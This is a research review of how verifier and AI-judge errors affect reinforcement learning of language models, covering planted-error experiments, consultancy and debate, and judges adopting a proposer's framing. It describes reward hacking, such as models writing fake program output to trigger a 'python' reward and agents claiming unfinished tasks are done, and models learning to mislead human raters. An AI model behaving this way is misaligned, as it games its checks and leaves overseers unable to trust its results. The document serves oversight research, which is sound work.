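Training has the opposite effect on systematic false rejections, which become less frequent. Suppose that 90% of the policy's right answers use a format that the judge handles badly, and the rest use another format. The judge accepts 20% of right answers in the first format and 90% in the second, so its false rejection rate starts at 73%. Under the copying rule used above, the ratio of second-format to first-format right answers grows by a factor of 4.5 each round. After four rounds, 98% of right answers use the second format and the false rejection rate is below 12%.

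The judge didn't change, but training moved the policy towards answers the judge accepts, so false rejections became rarer. In the earlier example, the same process made false acceptances more common. This is the best reason for treating the two errors differently, and it holds even if both do equal damage per answer. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* reports both patterns in actual training.

Rejecting right answers can do lasting damage even when the error limits itself. A policy can give up a format without harm, but a judge might instead reject right answers that use an unfamiliar method or admit some doubt. The policy would drop those habits just as readily, and the falling error rate would look like progress. When the checker in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* rejected everything written in English, one model switched to Chinese. The switch worked for arithmetic, but presumably not for the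 people who would have to read the answers.

### Where false rejection is just as costly

A policy can learn to avoid false rejections only if the judge accepts some of its right answers, and on hard problems it may produce few right answers. If 10% of its answers are right and it writes eight per question, 57% of these groups of eight contain at least one right answer. With a judge that accepts no wrong answers but rejects half of the right ones, only 34% of the groups contain an accepted answer, and the policy learns nothing from the rest. Reducing false acceptances wouldn't help, because this judge makes none.

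*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 mathematics answers rejected by a widely used program that compares a model's final answer with the answer key. Two language models both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) to be right. The most common causes of these wrong rejections were words in the answer, formatting and differences in notation. Early in a training run on difficult questions, the program found no right answer in 50% of the groups of answers to the same question, compared with 35% when the language models judged them. So 15% of the questions had produced at least one right answer but taught the policy nothing. Xu and colleagues argue that these are the worst questions to lose, because the policy has most to learn from a rare success on a hard problem.

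AI judges don't have this trouble with notation, but they do reject more right answers when problems are hard. *Variation in Verification* (2025) divided problems into four groups by difficulty and found that harder problems mainly reduced a judge's ability to recognise right answers. Its ability to spot wrong ones showed no consistent trend. The judges often worked out their own answer to compare with the proposer's, and on hard problems that answer was often wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that rejected 49% of right answers in the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% in the easiest. An average false rejection rate would hide this difference, and it would look tolerable while the judge was blocking progress on the problems where the policy had most to learn.

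The problem is worse when the judge rejects every answer in some field, because a policy that can change its format still can't choose its questions. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* points out that training in such a field can at best level off, however long it runs. More training would fix a policy that was only learning slowly.

A judge can also make both errors on the same question. Suppose a common misconception leads to a wrong answer on a physics problem, and the judge accepts 30% of right answers and 60% of answers based on the misconception. Its J on this question is then −0.3. If its J is 0.6 on nine other questions, the average over all ten is 0.51, but GRPO still teaches the policy the misconception on this one. Either cutting the false acceptance rate on this question from 60% to 20% or cutting the false rejection rate from 70% to 30% would make J positive.

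## What training experiments show about the two errors

To study the effects of the two errors, researchers take a checker that makes almost no mistakes, add errors of a known kind, and train a policy on its verdicts. They compare this policy with one trained on correct verdicts to see how much the errors hurt performance. Other experiments use the errors that real test suites and AI judges make. These experiments are more realistic, but they make it harder to tell which error caused which effect.

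### Errors planted in arithmetic

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* describes the most tightly controlled of these experiments. The models had to add and subtract between three and six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program with access to the exact answers graded the attempts, and the researchers made it give wrong verdicts according to a fixed rule. They trained two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with an algorithm similar to GRPO. The table gives the percentage of attempts that each model got right on 500 new questions after training. Before training, the figures were 20.6% for Qwen3 and 16.2% for OLMo3.

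| What the checker did wrong | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepted 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepted 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejected 20% of right answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejected 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejected right answers that used a common formula format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejected right answers that didn't use it | 85.1 | 84.6 |
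| Accepted numbers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepted numbers within 100% of the right one | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Accepted any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepted any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors and systematic false rejections lowered Qwen's results by at most a few points. The researchers describe both as delaying training, because the model eventually reaches a similar level. That description understates the effect in two of OLMo's results, which were still 9 and 13.5 points short after 500 steps. Both models still learned when the checker rejected everything in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo produced answers whose language the identification program got wrong.

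Systematic false acceptances did far more damage. When the checker accepted near misses, its false acceptance rate approached 100% by about step 50, so almost every answer earned the reward and learning stalled 16 to 43 points below the clean result. Learning stalled at a similar level under the "Certainly" rule. Under the "python" rule, both models lost even the ability they started with, although few of their answers contained the word at first. The stalls and collapses recurred when the researchers repeated the main runs with other random seeds and two other training algorithms. A shorter experiment with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo produced the same pattern.

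### Which false acceptances a policy learns to produce

The two keywords had such different effects because the models associated them with different ways of answering. Under the "Certainly" rule, a model opened with the word and then did the sum properly. Under the "python" rule, it wrote something resembling a program and made up the output. One such response gave −33.054 for the sum above, whose correct answer is 79.637.

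The researchers measure this difference with what they call the conditional advantage of a trigger. They collect answers from the model before training, calculate each answer's advantage from the true verdicts, and average the advantages of the answers that contain the trigger. A positive value means that these answers tend to be better than average. For example, suppose that 20% of all answers are right, which gives a right answer an advantage of +2 and a wrong one −0.5. If 30% of the answers containing the trigger are right, its conditional advantage is 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 0.5, or +0.25. If only 10% are right, it is −0.25.

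To test whether this number predicts what training will do, they trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular three-token phrase. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's answers before training. The paper describes four of the runs in detail.

| Phrase that triggered acceptance | Conditional advantage | Share of answers at the start | Right after training |
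|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

The first two phrases accompany competent addition. The model used them more and more, kept doing the sums, and stopped improving once nearly everything it wrote earned the reward. The last two phrases accompany poor answers to almost the same degree, but one was harmless and the other made the model collapse. "Let me verify" was rare enough that the reward for right answers led the model to stop using it. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions in the prompt, and the model learned to repeat those instructions without answering. The phrases differ in more than frequency, so this pair doesn't locate the threshold, but across all the runs the common phrases with negative values tended to cause collapse and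 the rare ones didn't.

A checker with a lower error rate can even produce a worse model. In another experiment, the researchers narrowed the range of near misses that the checker accepted to only the half above the right answer, or only the half below it. This checker accepted fewer wrong answers, so it began with a lower false acceptance rate and a higher J. Yet both models, especially OLMo, ended up worse than with the full range. The researchers suggest that a one-sided range pushes the model to overestimate or underestimate. If the right answer is 100 and the checker accepts anything from 90 to 110, a model whose answers vary a little earns the most reward when they center on 100. If the checker accepts only 100 to 110, the model earns the most reward when its answers center on 105, because half the answers centered on 100 would fall below the range.

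The damage also depends on how reliably the trick works. When the "python" rule took effect only 80% of the time, it slowed training greatly but no longer ruined it. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, as before, but began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the rule, and training was close to normal. This is what one would expect from the rewards. A model that gets a fifth of the sums right averages a reward of about 0.2 per answer by trying to solve them, compared with 0.8 by using the trick. Once the model can do the sums, solving them gives a reward of 1, more than the trick does.

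Some regularities are hard for models to exploit. When the researchers accepted any answer whose length fell within a certain interval, the models in most settings never learned to hit that interval consistently. The false acceptance rate stayed below 30%, and the only effect was a delay.

How exploitable an error is also depends on the policy. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen never wrote "python" during training, so the rule that had badly harmed the other models had no effect on it. The same model did worse than the others when near misses earned reward. Its accuracy fell at every tolerance except the narrowest, 0.01%, probably because it could already produce nearly correct numbers and earned no extra reward for exact ones.

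Using the accurate checker on one step in ten was enough to turn the stalls into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the model still kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working, so the faulty checker went on accepting everything and the model learned from the accurate checker's verdicts.

### The two error rates compared directly

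These experiments compare one kind of false acceptance with one kind of false rejection, and the two differ in more than direction, so a fairer test would hold everything else equal. Rad and colleagues came close by flipping verdicts at random while training a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python. Gupta and Joshi report that, with J fixed at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 when the verdicts were correct.

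False acceptances therefore did more harm, but the difference was only 1.4 points, while even the milder mix of errors caused a loss of 4.8. The arithmetic experiments also compare, at equal J, randomly accepting half of the wrong answers with randomly rejecting half of the right ones. Qwen lost slightly more from the false acceptances, while OLMo lost more than twice as much from the false rejections. In Rad and colleagues' theory, false rejections are the worse error once most answers are right, which might explain OLMo's result. But Qwen went through the same stage without a similar loss, so the explanation is incomplete. If it matters whether random errors are false acceptances or false rejections, the effect is small, and the same type isn't always worse.

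Plesner and colleagues tested a grid of 25 combinations of the two error rates. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and measured the average share of tests that its programs passed on 90 other problems. The table shows the best score in each run. Training on correct verdicts gave 0.900.

| False rejection rate | False acceptance 5% | 15% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
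|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.887 | 0.878 |
| 15% | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.886 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 0.864 |
| 40% | 0.891 | 0.901 | 0.895 | 0.851 | 0.823 |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.843 | 0.781 |

The paper proves that this experiment can't distinguish the two errors, because of the way the researchers introduced them, so comparing the lower left of the table with the upper right doesn't show which error is worse. The model reached 0.896 with 50% false rejections and 5% false acceptances (lower left), and 0.878 with the rates swapped (upper right).

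For each group of answers to a question, the software randomly and independently decides whether to count every passed test as failed and whether to count every failed test as passed. The group's advantages are correct if it does neither and exactly reversed if it does both. If it does only one, whichever it is, all the answers receive the same reward and the policy learns nothing from that question. With rates of 30% and 5%, the group is intact 66.5% of the time, reversed 1.5% of the time and useless the other 32%, regardless of which error has which rate.

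(The software also subtracts a fixed penalty when an answer contains no code, and this complicates the proof slightly without changing its conclusion.)

Differences between mirrored cells therefore reflect chance. The largest is 2.6 points, in favour of false acceptances, which gives a rough idea of how much a single run can vary by chance. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper as advising developers to put precision first, meaning that few of the accepted answers should be wrong. The current version gives no such advice and warns that the grid does not show that avoiding one error is generally better than avoiding the other.

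In the bottom right cell, both error rates are 50%, so J is zero, yet the model still improved from 0.487 to 0.781. The penalty for missing code was still accurate, and before training, the model often ran out of space before finishing an answer. Some of the apparent tolerance for bad verdicts in this experiment may therefore come from the model learning to finish its answers.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with AI judges that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the model reached 0.871. With a four-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the rewards from that judge kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct programs, but a smaller share of the programs accepted by the smaller judge were correct. These false acceptances may well have done the damage, but there was only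 one run per judge, and the researchers measured each judge on the answers of the policy it had trained. A policy that writes more bad programs makes any judge's acceptances less reliable, so the smaller judge's low precision could be partly a result of the bad training as well as its cause.

### Harmless false acceptances and costly false rejections

Two studies of naturally occurring errors give evidence against the claim that false acceptance is the worse error. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* describes an experiment with weak unit tests. Its plan, including the threshold for a meaningful loss, was fixed in advance. Five runs rewarded a small Qwen coding model for passing the original tests, about three per task, on 250 Python tasks. Another five rewarded it for passing about 105 generated tests per task. All runs lasted 400 steps and differed only in the tests used for reward.

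Models trained with the weak tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training. On new tasks scored with the larger set of tests, they were only 0.20 points behind, and the loss was no more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence. Two other model families showed the same pattern.

An audit of all 2,821 programs that earned a reward but failed the larger test set found that 48% were actually wrong. Most of the others had failed for reasons such as faulty generated tests, invalid inputs or time limits. In 12% of the groups with any accepted program, every accepted program failed the larger test set, so training positively reinforced only programs that had failed it.

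Even so, wrong programs' share of the rewards hardly changed, going from 14.5% to 15.2%. The bugs that got through differed from task to task, so the model had no general trick to learn. In the task where the weak tests missed the most, the 55 programs that the audit confirmed as wrong were all different. Models without this training made the same mistakes. Right and wrong programs that passed earned the same reward, so nothing favoured the wrong ones.

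This result comes from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, which improved on new tasks by only 1.6 to 2.9 points whichever tests they trained on. The experiment can't rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be a substantial part of that gain. Larger models in longer runs might also discover something these didn't.

*TinyV*, which found that 38.5% of rejected mathematics answers were right, tested a way to reduce these false rejections. It added a small language model that rechecks whatever the rule-based program rejects and can overrule it. According to Gupta and Joshi, this raised the average final score from 51.82 to 54.46 and made each training step take about 6% longer. The paper doesn't report how many wrong answers the second model let through, so the change may have replaced some false rejections with false acceptances, but the higher score made it worthwhile even if it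 did.

A gain of 2.6 points in one experiment and a loss of 0.2 in another don't show that false rejection is worse, because the tasks, models and error rates all differ. Plesner and colleagues make a similar point about *TinyV* and their own judges. Rechecking rejected answers is a different intervention from replacing the whole judge, so the two results don't conflict. But the two studies do show that accepting wrong answers isn't always the more harmful error in practice.

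### Learning only from rejections

If a checker's rejections are much more reliable than its acceptances, a developer could use only the rejections. For example, a program that fails a test has a definite fault, but one that passes a few tests may still have faults the tests missed. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind *TinyV*) introduces NOPO, a method that makes rejected answers less likely and never directly reinforces accepted ones.

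The researchers first measured how far each verdict could be trusted. The figures below are for answers from a four-billion-parameter Qwen model before training.

| Problems and checker | Rejected answers that were wrong | Accepted answers that were wrong | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO (programming), public tests | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming), public tests | 100% | 24.0% | 89.2% |
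| CodeContests (programming), public tests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles), checks of format and basic constraints | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics), the model looking for its own errors | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

The 100% figures hold by definition, because a correct program passes every valid test and a correct grid meets every constraint. On TACO, only 12% of wrong programs passed the tests, but right programs were so rare that nearly two thirds of the programs that passed were wrong. The last row is the closest to an AI judge. The model accepted 87.5% of its wrong answers, and the other figures imply that it rejected only about 0.5% of its right ones. Its J was therefore only about 0.12, but when it reported an error, it was nearly always right.

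Suppressing bad answers is risky, because it tells the model what to avoid without telling it what to write. NOPO limits this in two ways. Before training, the researchers keep a copy of the model as a reference. The pressure on a rejected answer depends on how likely the current model is to write it compared with the reference:

pressure = 2r ÷ (1 + r), where r = (current probability ÷ reference probability)^β

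The constant β controls how sharply the pressure falls as an answer becomes less likely. When β is 1, the pressure is 1 if the answer is as likely as it was originally, and 0.18 if it is a tenth as likely as it was originally. The method therefore pushes much less against answers it has already made rare.

The second safeguard multiplies the pressure by the share of the group that the checker accepted. If it accepted 12 of 16 answers, the other four count at 75% strength. If it accepted none, the method ignores the whole group, since there is no sign that the model can write anything better. Because the share includes wrongly accepted answers, they also affect how strongly the model learns.

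Xu and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen model on five sets of problems, counting a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts was right. The smaller model solved an average of 46.9% of problems before training, 48.9% after GRPO and 52.9% after NOPO. The larger model solved 44.9%, 48.3% and 52.1%. NOPO scored highest in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was the larger model on OlympiadBench, where the checker caught only 8.8% of wrong answers and so gave NOPO very little to learn from.

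With a single attempt, GRPO does better than NOPO. On CodeContests, the smaller model solved 25.0% of problems before training, 26.9% after NOPO and 37.2% after GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, it solved 26.0% before training, 25.3% after NOPO and 29.4% after GRPO. NOPO overtakes GRPO when the model has more attempts, and its lead on CodeContests grows to 18 points at 512 attempts.

These results support giving the two verdicts different weight when one is more reliable, but they are weaker evidence that false acceptances cause the harm. GRPO concentrates a model on a few ways of answering, which helps on the first attempt but leaves less variety by the 500th. Rad and colleagues derive this loss of variety even for a checker that makes no mistakes. NOPO reinforces no answers, so it could do better over many attempts even if the accepted answers were all correct. On CodeContests, four fifths of the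 accepted programs were correct, and GRPO's large lead on the first attempt shows the loss from not reinforcing them.

### Exploitability matters more than direction

Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that the damage depends mainly on whether the policy can find an error and reproduce it, and less on how often the judge errs. The experiments above fit this conclusion well. Randomly accepting half of all wrong answers lowered performance by a few points, weak tests had almost no measurable effect, and a single rare keyword could destroy a model. Systematic false rejections mostly caused delays.

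The survey also has evidence from AI judges, whose loopholes are less clear-cut than a keyword. In one study, researchers gave a judge eight biases. The policy began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps but never learned to exploit the other two. In another, a weak judge marked medical answers against a list of criteria. Of the criteria it newly marked as met, the share it had marked wrongly rose from 39% to 65% during training, while a strong judge showed no such trend. Gupta and Joshi cite several other studies in which policies learned to produce superficial patterns that fooled AI judges, sometimes until training collapsed.

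This evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. It may also be circular. If researchers call an error exploitable only after a policy has exploited it, the finding predicts nothing. Conditional advantage is meant to predict exploitation, but calculating it requires a suspected trigger and the true verdicts, and a developer who relies on an AI judge may have neither. The audit in the study of weak tests predicted, before training, which tasks would produce the most false acceptances, but it couldn't have predicted that the number of false acceptances would stay flat.

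The experiments therefore support Elasky and colleagues' first claim only for false acceptances that the policy can learn to exploit. AI judges probably make more of these exploitable errors than unit tests do, since they respond to how an answer reads and tend to err towards acceptance. In one mathematics test that Gupta and Joshi cite, a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A critic could halve a judge's false acceptance rate by catching many scattered mistakes and still miss the one kind of wrong answer that the policy would learn to give more often.

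## How one-sided argument moves a judge towards agreement

If a policy can learn to produce whatever earns false acceptances, a persuasive defence of its own answer is an obvious thing for it to learn. Elasky and colleagues' second claim is about the effect on the judge: "Consultancy raises agreement with the proposer indiscriminately." The word "indiscriminately" needs the most testing, which requires knowing how the judge rules when the proposer doesn't argue.

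### The judge's lean before anyone argues

Many model judges are already biased towards accepting answers. Gupta and Joshi cite one that accepted 33.6% of wrong mathematics answers but rejected only 16.2% of right ones.

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found the same bias in judges of computer-use agents, which are models that operate websites and apps by clicking and typing. Human annotators decided whether each of 1,019 recorded runs had completed its task, and 27 models judged the same recordings. The judges accepted failed runs far more often than they rejected successful ones. In a typical wrong acceptance, the agent claimed to have finished the task and the judge accepted the claim. On a subset of hard cases, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time and the average judge 52%.

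These recordings include the agent's own commentary, and the judges relied on it more than on the screenshots. Part of the judges' lean may therefore come from one-sided argument, even though the setup was not designed as a consultancy.

Some judges are too strict and reject many right answers. Gupta and Joshi mention AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores mathematics answers, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The wrong answers in that test were artificial, which may have made them easier to catch. Claude Opus 4.5 also rejected many right answers when Elasky and colleagues showed it solutions to logic puzzles without any defence. A push towards agreement partly corrects a strict judge but makes an already lenient one worse.

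### Letting the consultant choose

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* tested assigned consultancy, in which a consultant defends one of two answers, chosen at random, to a question about a story the judge can't read. Model judges were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance, and human judges were right 78% of the time. The researchers then generated several versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive. This helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones, and the model judge's accuracy fell. The researchers suggest that the consultants, which developers had trained to be helpful and honest, already argued well for the truth and had more room to improve at defending falsehoods. These models date from 2023.

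*Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger's 2024 post, proposes letting the consultant choose which answer to defend. The reward is still the judge's estimate of how likely that answer is to be right. Suppose the best case for the right answer brings the judge to 70% and the best case for the wrong one to 55%. A consultant that has learned to maximise its reward will defend the right answer, even if it would prefer to mislead. After training, Roger would take the consultant's choice as the answer, without consulting the judge.

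The argument still holds if the judge is erratic. A weak judge might rate the true case slightly higher on average but react so unpredictably that the outcome of any single debate is nearly random. A consultant that can't predict these reactions still gets the most reward on average by defending the truth every time. The open form also lets a model work out the problem before choosing a side. If the experimenters have already told it to argue that a mathematical statement is true, it has little reason to attempt a long calculation that might show the statement is false.

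All of this depends on the truth being easier to defend. Akbir Khan, the first author of the study of persuasive debaters, replied that a non-expert often can't tell whether an argument is sound. Khan could write plausible arguments that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one of them might accept either. If the wrong answer has the more convincing case, letting the consultant choose which answer to defend makes things worse, because a dishonest consultant can defend the wrong one every time, while random assignment would make it defend the right one half the time. Roger accepted that open consultancy would probably do worse than debate for very capable models, but considered it an empirical question when this would start to matter.

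### A good score for trusting the consultant

Letting the consultant choose which answer to defend also changes what a judge's accuracy means. One of the researchers behind the earlier consultancy experiments pointed out under Roger's post that if a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can defer to it and be right 90% of the time "while not supervising it at all". Assigned consultancy was split evenly between right and wrong answers to prevent this, so that a judge that always agrees scores 50%.

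Kenton and colleagues ran into the problem when they tested both forms. They created the open form by reusing their assigned consultancies, keeping only those in which the assigned answer matched the one the consultant model gave when asked directly. Roger commented on their forum post about the results that the weak judges would have scored higher by just trusting the consultant. Kenton checked the code and found that it had selected the answers using the weak judge's choices instead of the consultant's. Once the mistake was fixed, the weak judges' accuracy rose to roughly the consultant's own.

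In the published version, the consultant chose correctly on 88% of questions about a text the judge couldn't see, 84% of questions where both models had the same text, and 71% of questions with images. The judges found the consultant about equally convincing when its choice was right and when it was wrong. A judge that agreed every time would be 84% accurate on the questions where both models had the same text, but its Youden's J would be zero. High accuracy in open consultancy may therefore reflect the consultant's accuracy more than the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

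Judges did about equally well in both forms of consultancy when the consultant defended a right answer, but when it defended a wrong one, they did worse if it had chosen the answer itself. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average, so the judge is also less able to spot the mistake. Assigned consultancy includes wrong answers to easy questions, which a judge can often reject without help. Its even split between right and wrong answers makes consultancy look weak overall but may understate how well a consultant can defend its own mistakes.

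The judge's trust in the consultant also undermines training. Roger warned that if the judge learns that the consultant is usually right, it may give every defence the highest score, and the policy learns nothing from equal rewards. The proposed remedy is for the judge to rate each argument as if the consultant had been assigned its side at random rather than choosing it, which is difficult for a judge that can't follow the argument.

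### What the defence adds to the answer

Kenton and colleagues didn't have judges rule on the consultant's chosen answer without seeing the consultant's defence of it, so their results can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the answer. The May 2026 experiments can separate the two because they include both answer-only judging and open consultancy, which adds two speeches in the answer's favour.

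The effect was clearest on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Reading the defence cut Gemini 3 Flash's false rejections from 10.8% to 0.8% of all verdicts but raised its false acceptances from 13.3% to 18.3%. Opus 4.5's false rejections fell from 21.0% to 2.5%, and its false acceptances rose from 16.0% to 27.7%. Both judges made fewer errors overall, but more of their verdicts would reward a wrong answer.

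This pattern did not appear on code. False acceptances fell from 17.0% to 16.0% of verdicts with Qwen3.5-35B as judge, but rose from 13.0% to 13.5% with gpt-oss-20B and from 11.3% to 13.3% with Qwen3-4B, the weakest of the three.

Testing whether one-sided argument moves a judge towards agreement "indiscriminately" requires separate rates for right and wrong answers instead of shares of all verdicts. Each cell below shows answer-only judging first and open consultancy second.

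| Judge and task | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, puzzles | 65% → 96% | 40% → 70% | 0.25 → 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 84% → 99% | 41% → 49% | 0.43 → 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 94% → 95% | 65% → 61% | 0.29 → 0.34 |
| gpt-oss-20B, code | 95% → 93% | 40% → 42% | 0.54 → 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 79% → 84% | 32% → 38% | 0.46 → 0.46 |

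The defence made Opus 4.5 more likely to accept answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Its acceptance rate rose by 31 percentage points for right answers and 30 for wrong ones. It reversed 42 of its 119 verdicts, 39 of them from rejection to acceptance. Its accuracy still rose from 63% to 70%, because 72 of the 119 answers were right and accepting more answers therefore corrected more verdicts than it spoiled.

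Qwen3-4B shows the same even shift on a much smaller scale, about five or six points for both right and wrong answers. With Gemini 3 Flash, acceptance rose about twice as much for right answers as for wrong ones, so the defence seems to have carried some information. That comparison is less well controlled than the others, because the two Gemini runs didn't always use the same initial answers. The published figures imply that 81 of the 120 initial answers were right in the answer-only run and 75 in the consultancy run.

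The claim fails for the other two code judges. Qwen3.5-35B changed 115 of its 988 verdicts after reading the defence, 58 towards acceptance and 57 towards rejection, and did slightly better on both kinds of answer. The judge gpt-oss-20B agreed a little less often than before and did slightly worse on both. Elasky and colleagues are more careful in an appendix than in the sentence about indiscriminate agreement. They call the value of one-sided advocacy "mixed" there and say that it can inform the judge, mislead it or just make it more inclined to agree.

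The effect on code may be weak because the prompt told judges to treat the proposer's defence as biased. Elasky and colleagues removed this warning and three other instructions from the prompt and reran Qwen3.5-35B. Its macro-F1 rose by about 0.08 both with and without the defence, but remained about 0.03 higher with it, so the warning probably wasn't what protected this judge.

### Mathematics, where the defence hurt

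The results that Elasky and colleagues added in June 2026 are the worst for consultancy. They tested the three pairs of models from the code experiments on mathematics, and the defence lowered the judge's macro-F1 for every pair.

| Proposer and judge | Code, answer only → with defence | Mathematics, answer only → with defence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 → 0.692 | 0.641 → 0.535 |
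| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 → 0.777 | 0.750 → 0.682 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.729 → 0.741 | 0.625 → 0.541 |

Since the models are the same, the difference must come from the task or its prompts. Elasky and colleagues read transcripts from the less capable models and concluded that full consultancy produced much more false agreement than answer-only judging did. They don't give separate error rates for mathematics, so a reader can't repeat the calculation above. But macro-F1 needn't fall much when a judge becomes equally more likely to accept right and wrong answers. For Opus 4.5 on the puzzles, acceptance rose by about 30 points while macro-F1 fell only from 0.621 to 0.615. The mathematics judges' macro-F1 fell by 0.07 to 0.11, which suggests that they also became worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and that would be more damaging than indiscriminate agreement.

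The information the judge already had may explain part of the contrast, though nobody has tested this. On the puzzles, the defence explains the rule behind a grid, which teaches something to a judge that couldn't find the rule alone. In the pilot debates on mathematics, the prompt asked the proposer to show its work from the start. If the later experiments did the same, the judge had already read the derivation, and the defence could add little beyond emphasis. Code differs again because a judge can trace a program on an input of its own, whatever the proposer says.

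### Checking an answer against the proposer's own rule

A judge can check an answer carefully and still accept a wrong one if the proposer has decided what the judge checks. Elasky and colleagues call this frame inheritance. The judge adopts the proposer's rule, or its way of dividing up the problem, and tests the answer against that instead of against the problem itself. In the toy task from earlier, the proposer's defence is that its program reads every number and keeps the largest so far. A judge that tries the list 3, 9, 4 will see the program do this. The fault is in the program's starting value, which the proposer never mentions.

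The paper's example is ARC-AGI-2 puzzle 269e22fb. Opus 4.6 proposed an answer and explained it as a pattern of four quadrants, with copies of the input grid in the top left and bottom right and mirror images of it in the other two. Opus 4.5, the judge, went through the answer row by row, confirmed that the rows matched the input as the explanation described, and accepted the answer even though 165 of its cells were wrong.

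The judge could have discovered this from the puzzle's third worked example, which also starts from a ten-by-ten grid. The bottom-right quadrant of that example's output is not a copy of the input, which refutes the rule, but the judge compared the answer only with the proposer's description.

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus classify the judges' reasoning, and it found frame inheritance in 89% to 100% of false acceptances on the puzzles. The same dependence on the proposer's rule would also explain why false rejections fell. Without a defence, the judges tried to work out the rule themselves, sometimes got it slightly wrong, and then rejected a correct grid for breaking it. Opus 4.5 can solve only 28.8% of these puzzles alone and Gemini 3 Flash even fewer, so their own rules were often poor substitutes for a correct one from the proposer.

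Frame inheritance can't be the whole explanation for the rise in false acceptances, though, because it accounted for just as large a share of those made without any defence. A judge can apparently pick up the proposer's rule from the answer alone. The speeches may make the rule more explicit and easier to confirm, so the judge adopts it more often, but the classification covers only wrong verdicts and doesn't measure how often judges adopted the proposer's rule overall.

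Among correct verdicts, all five judges did their own checking more often with the defence than without it. The share rose from 67% to 82% for gpt-oss-20B and from 78% to 88% for Gemini 3 Flash. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that judges stop checking once they have read a confident defence. The puzzle judges did check, but they checked the wrong thing.

Simple shortcuts were more common on code. When gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B accepted a wrong program, they had taken a shortcut in 92% to 100% of cases, usually by restating the proposer's claims as if that verified them. In 35% to 70% of false acceptances across the three code judges, the judge ran only the test cases already in the transcript. This resembles frame inheritance but is milder, since the judge does some work while using examples the other models chose.

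All these figures come from one model's reading of the transcripts, and no human has checked a sample. For code, the model read only about 20 transcripts of each kind of verdict. The large differences are probably real, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

### People who check and become more confident

Human judges are open to the same influence. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training a model on human approval could make it better at convincing people without making it right more often, as the title of their paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, suggests. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

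Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied people judging a consultant that chose its own answers. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each 48 questions with two possible answers, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read an answer and explanation from a 2023 version of GPT-4, knowing that the model was usually but not always right, and gave a new estimate. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a third estimate.

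The model was right on 75% of the questions. After their research, participants were right on 74% in one group and 73% in the other, no better than if they had trusted the model throughout. Their confidence in its answer rose when they read it and again after the research, even when the answer was wrong. It rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research gave them some information, but not enough to lower their confidence in wrong answers.

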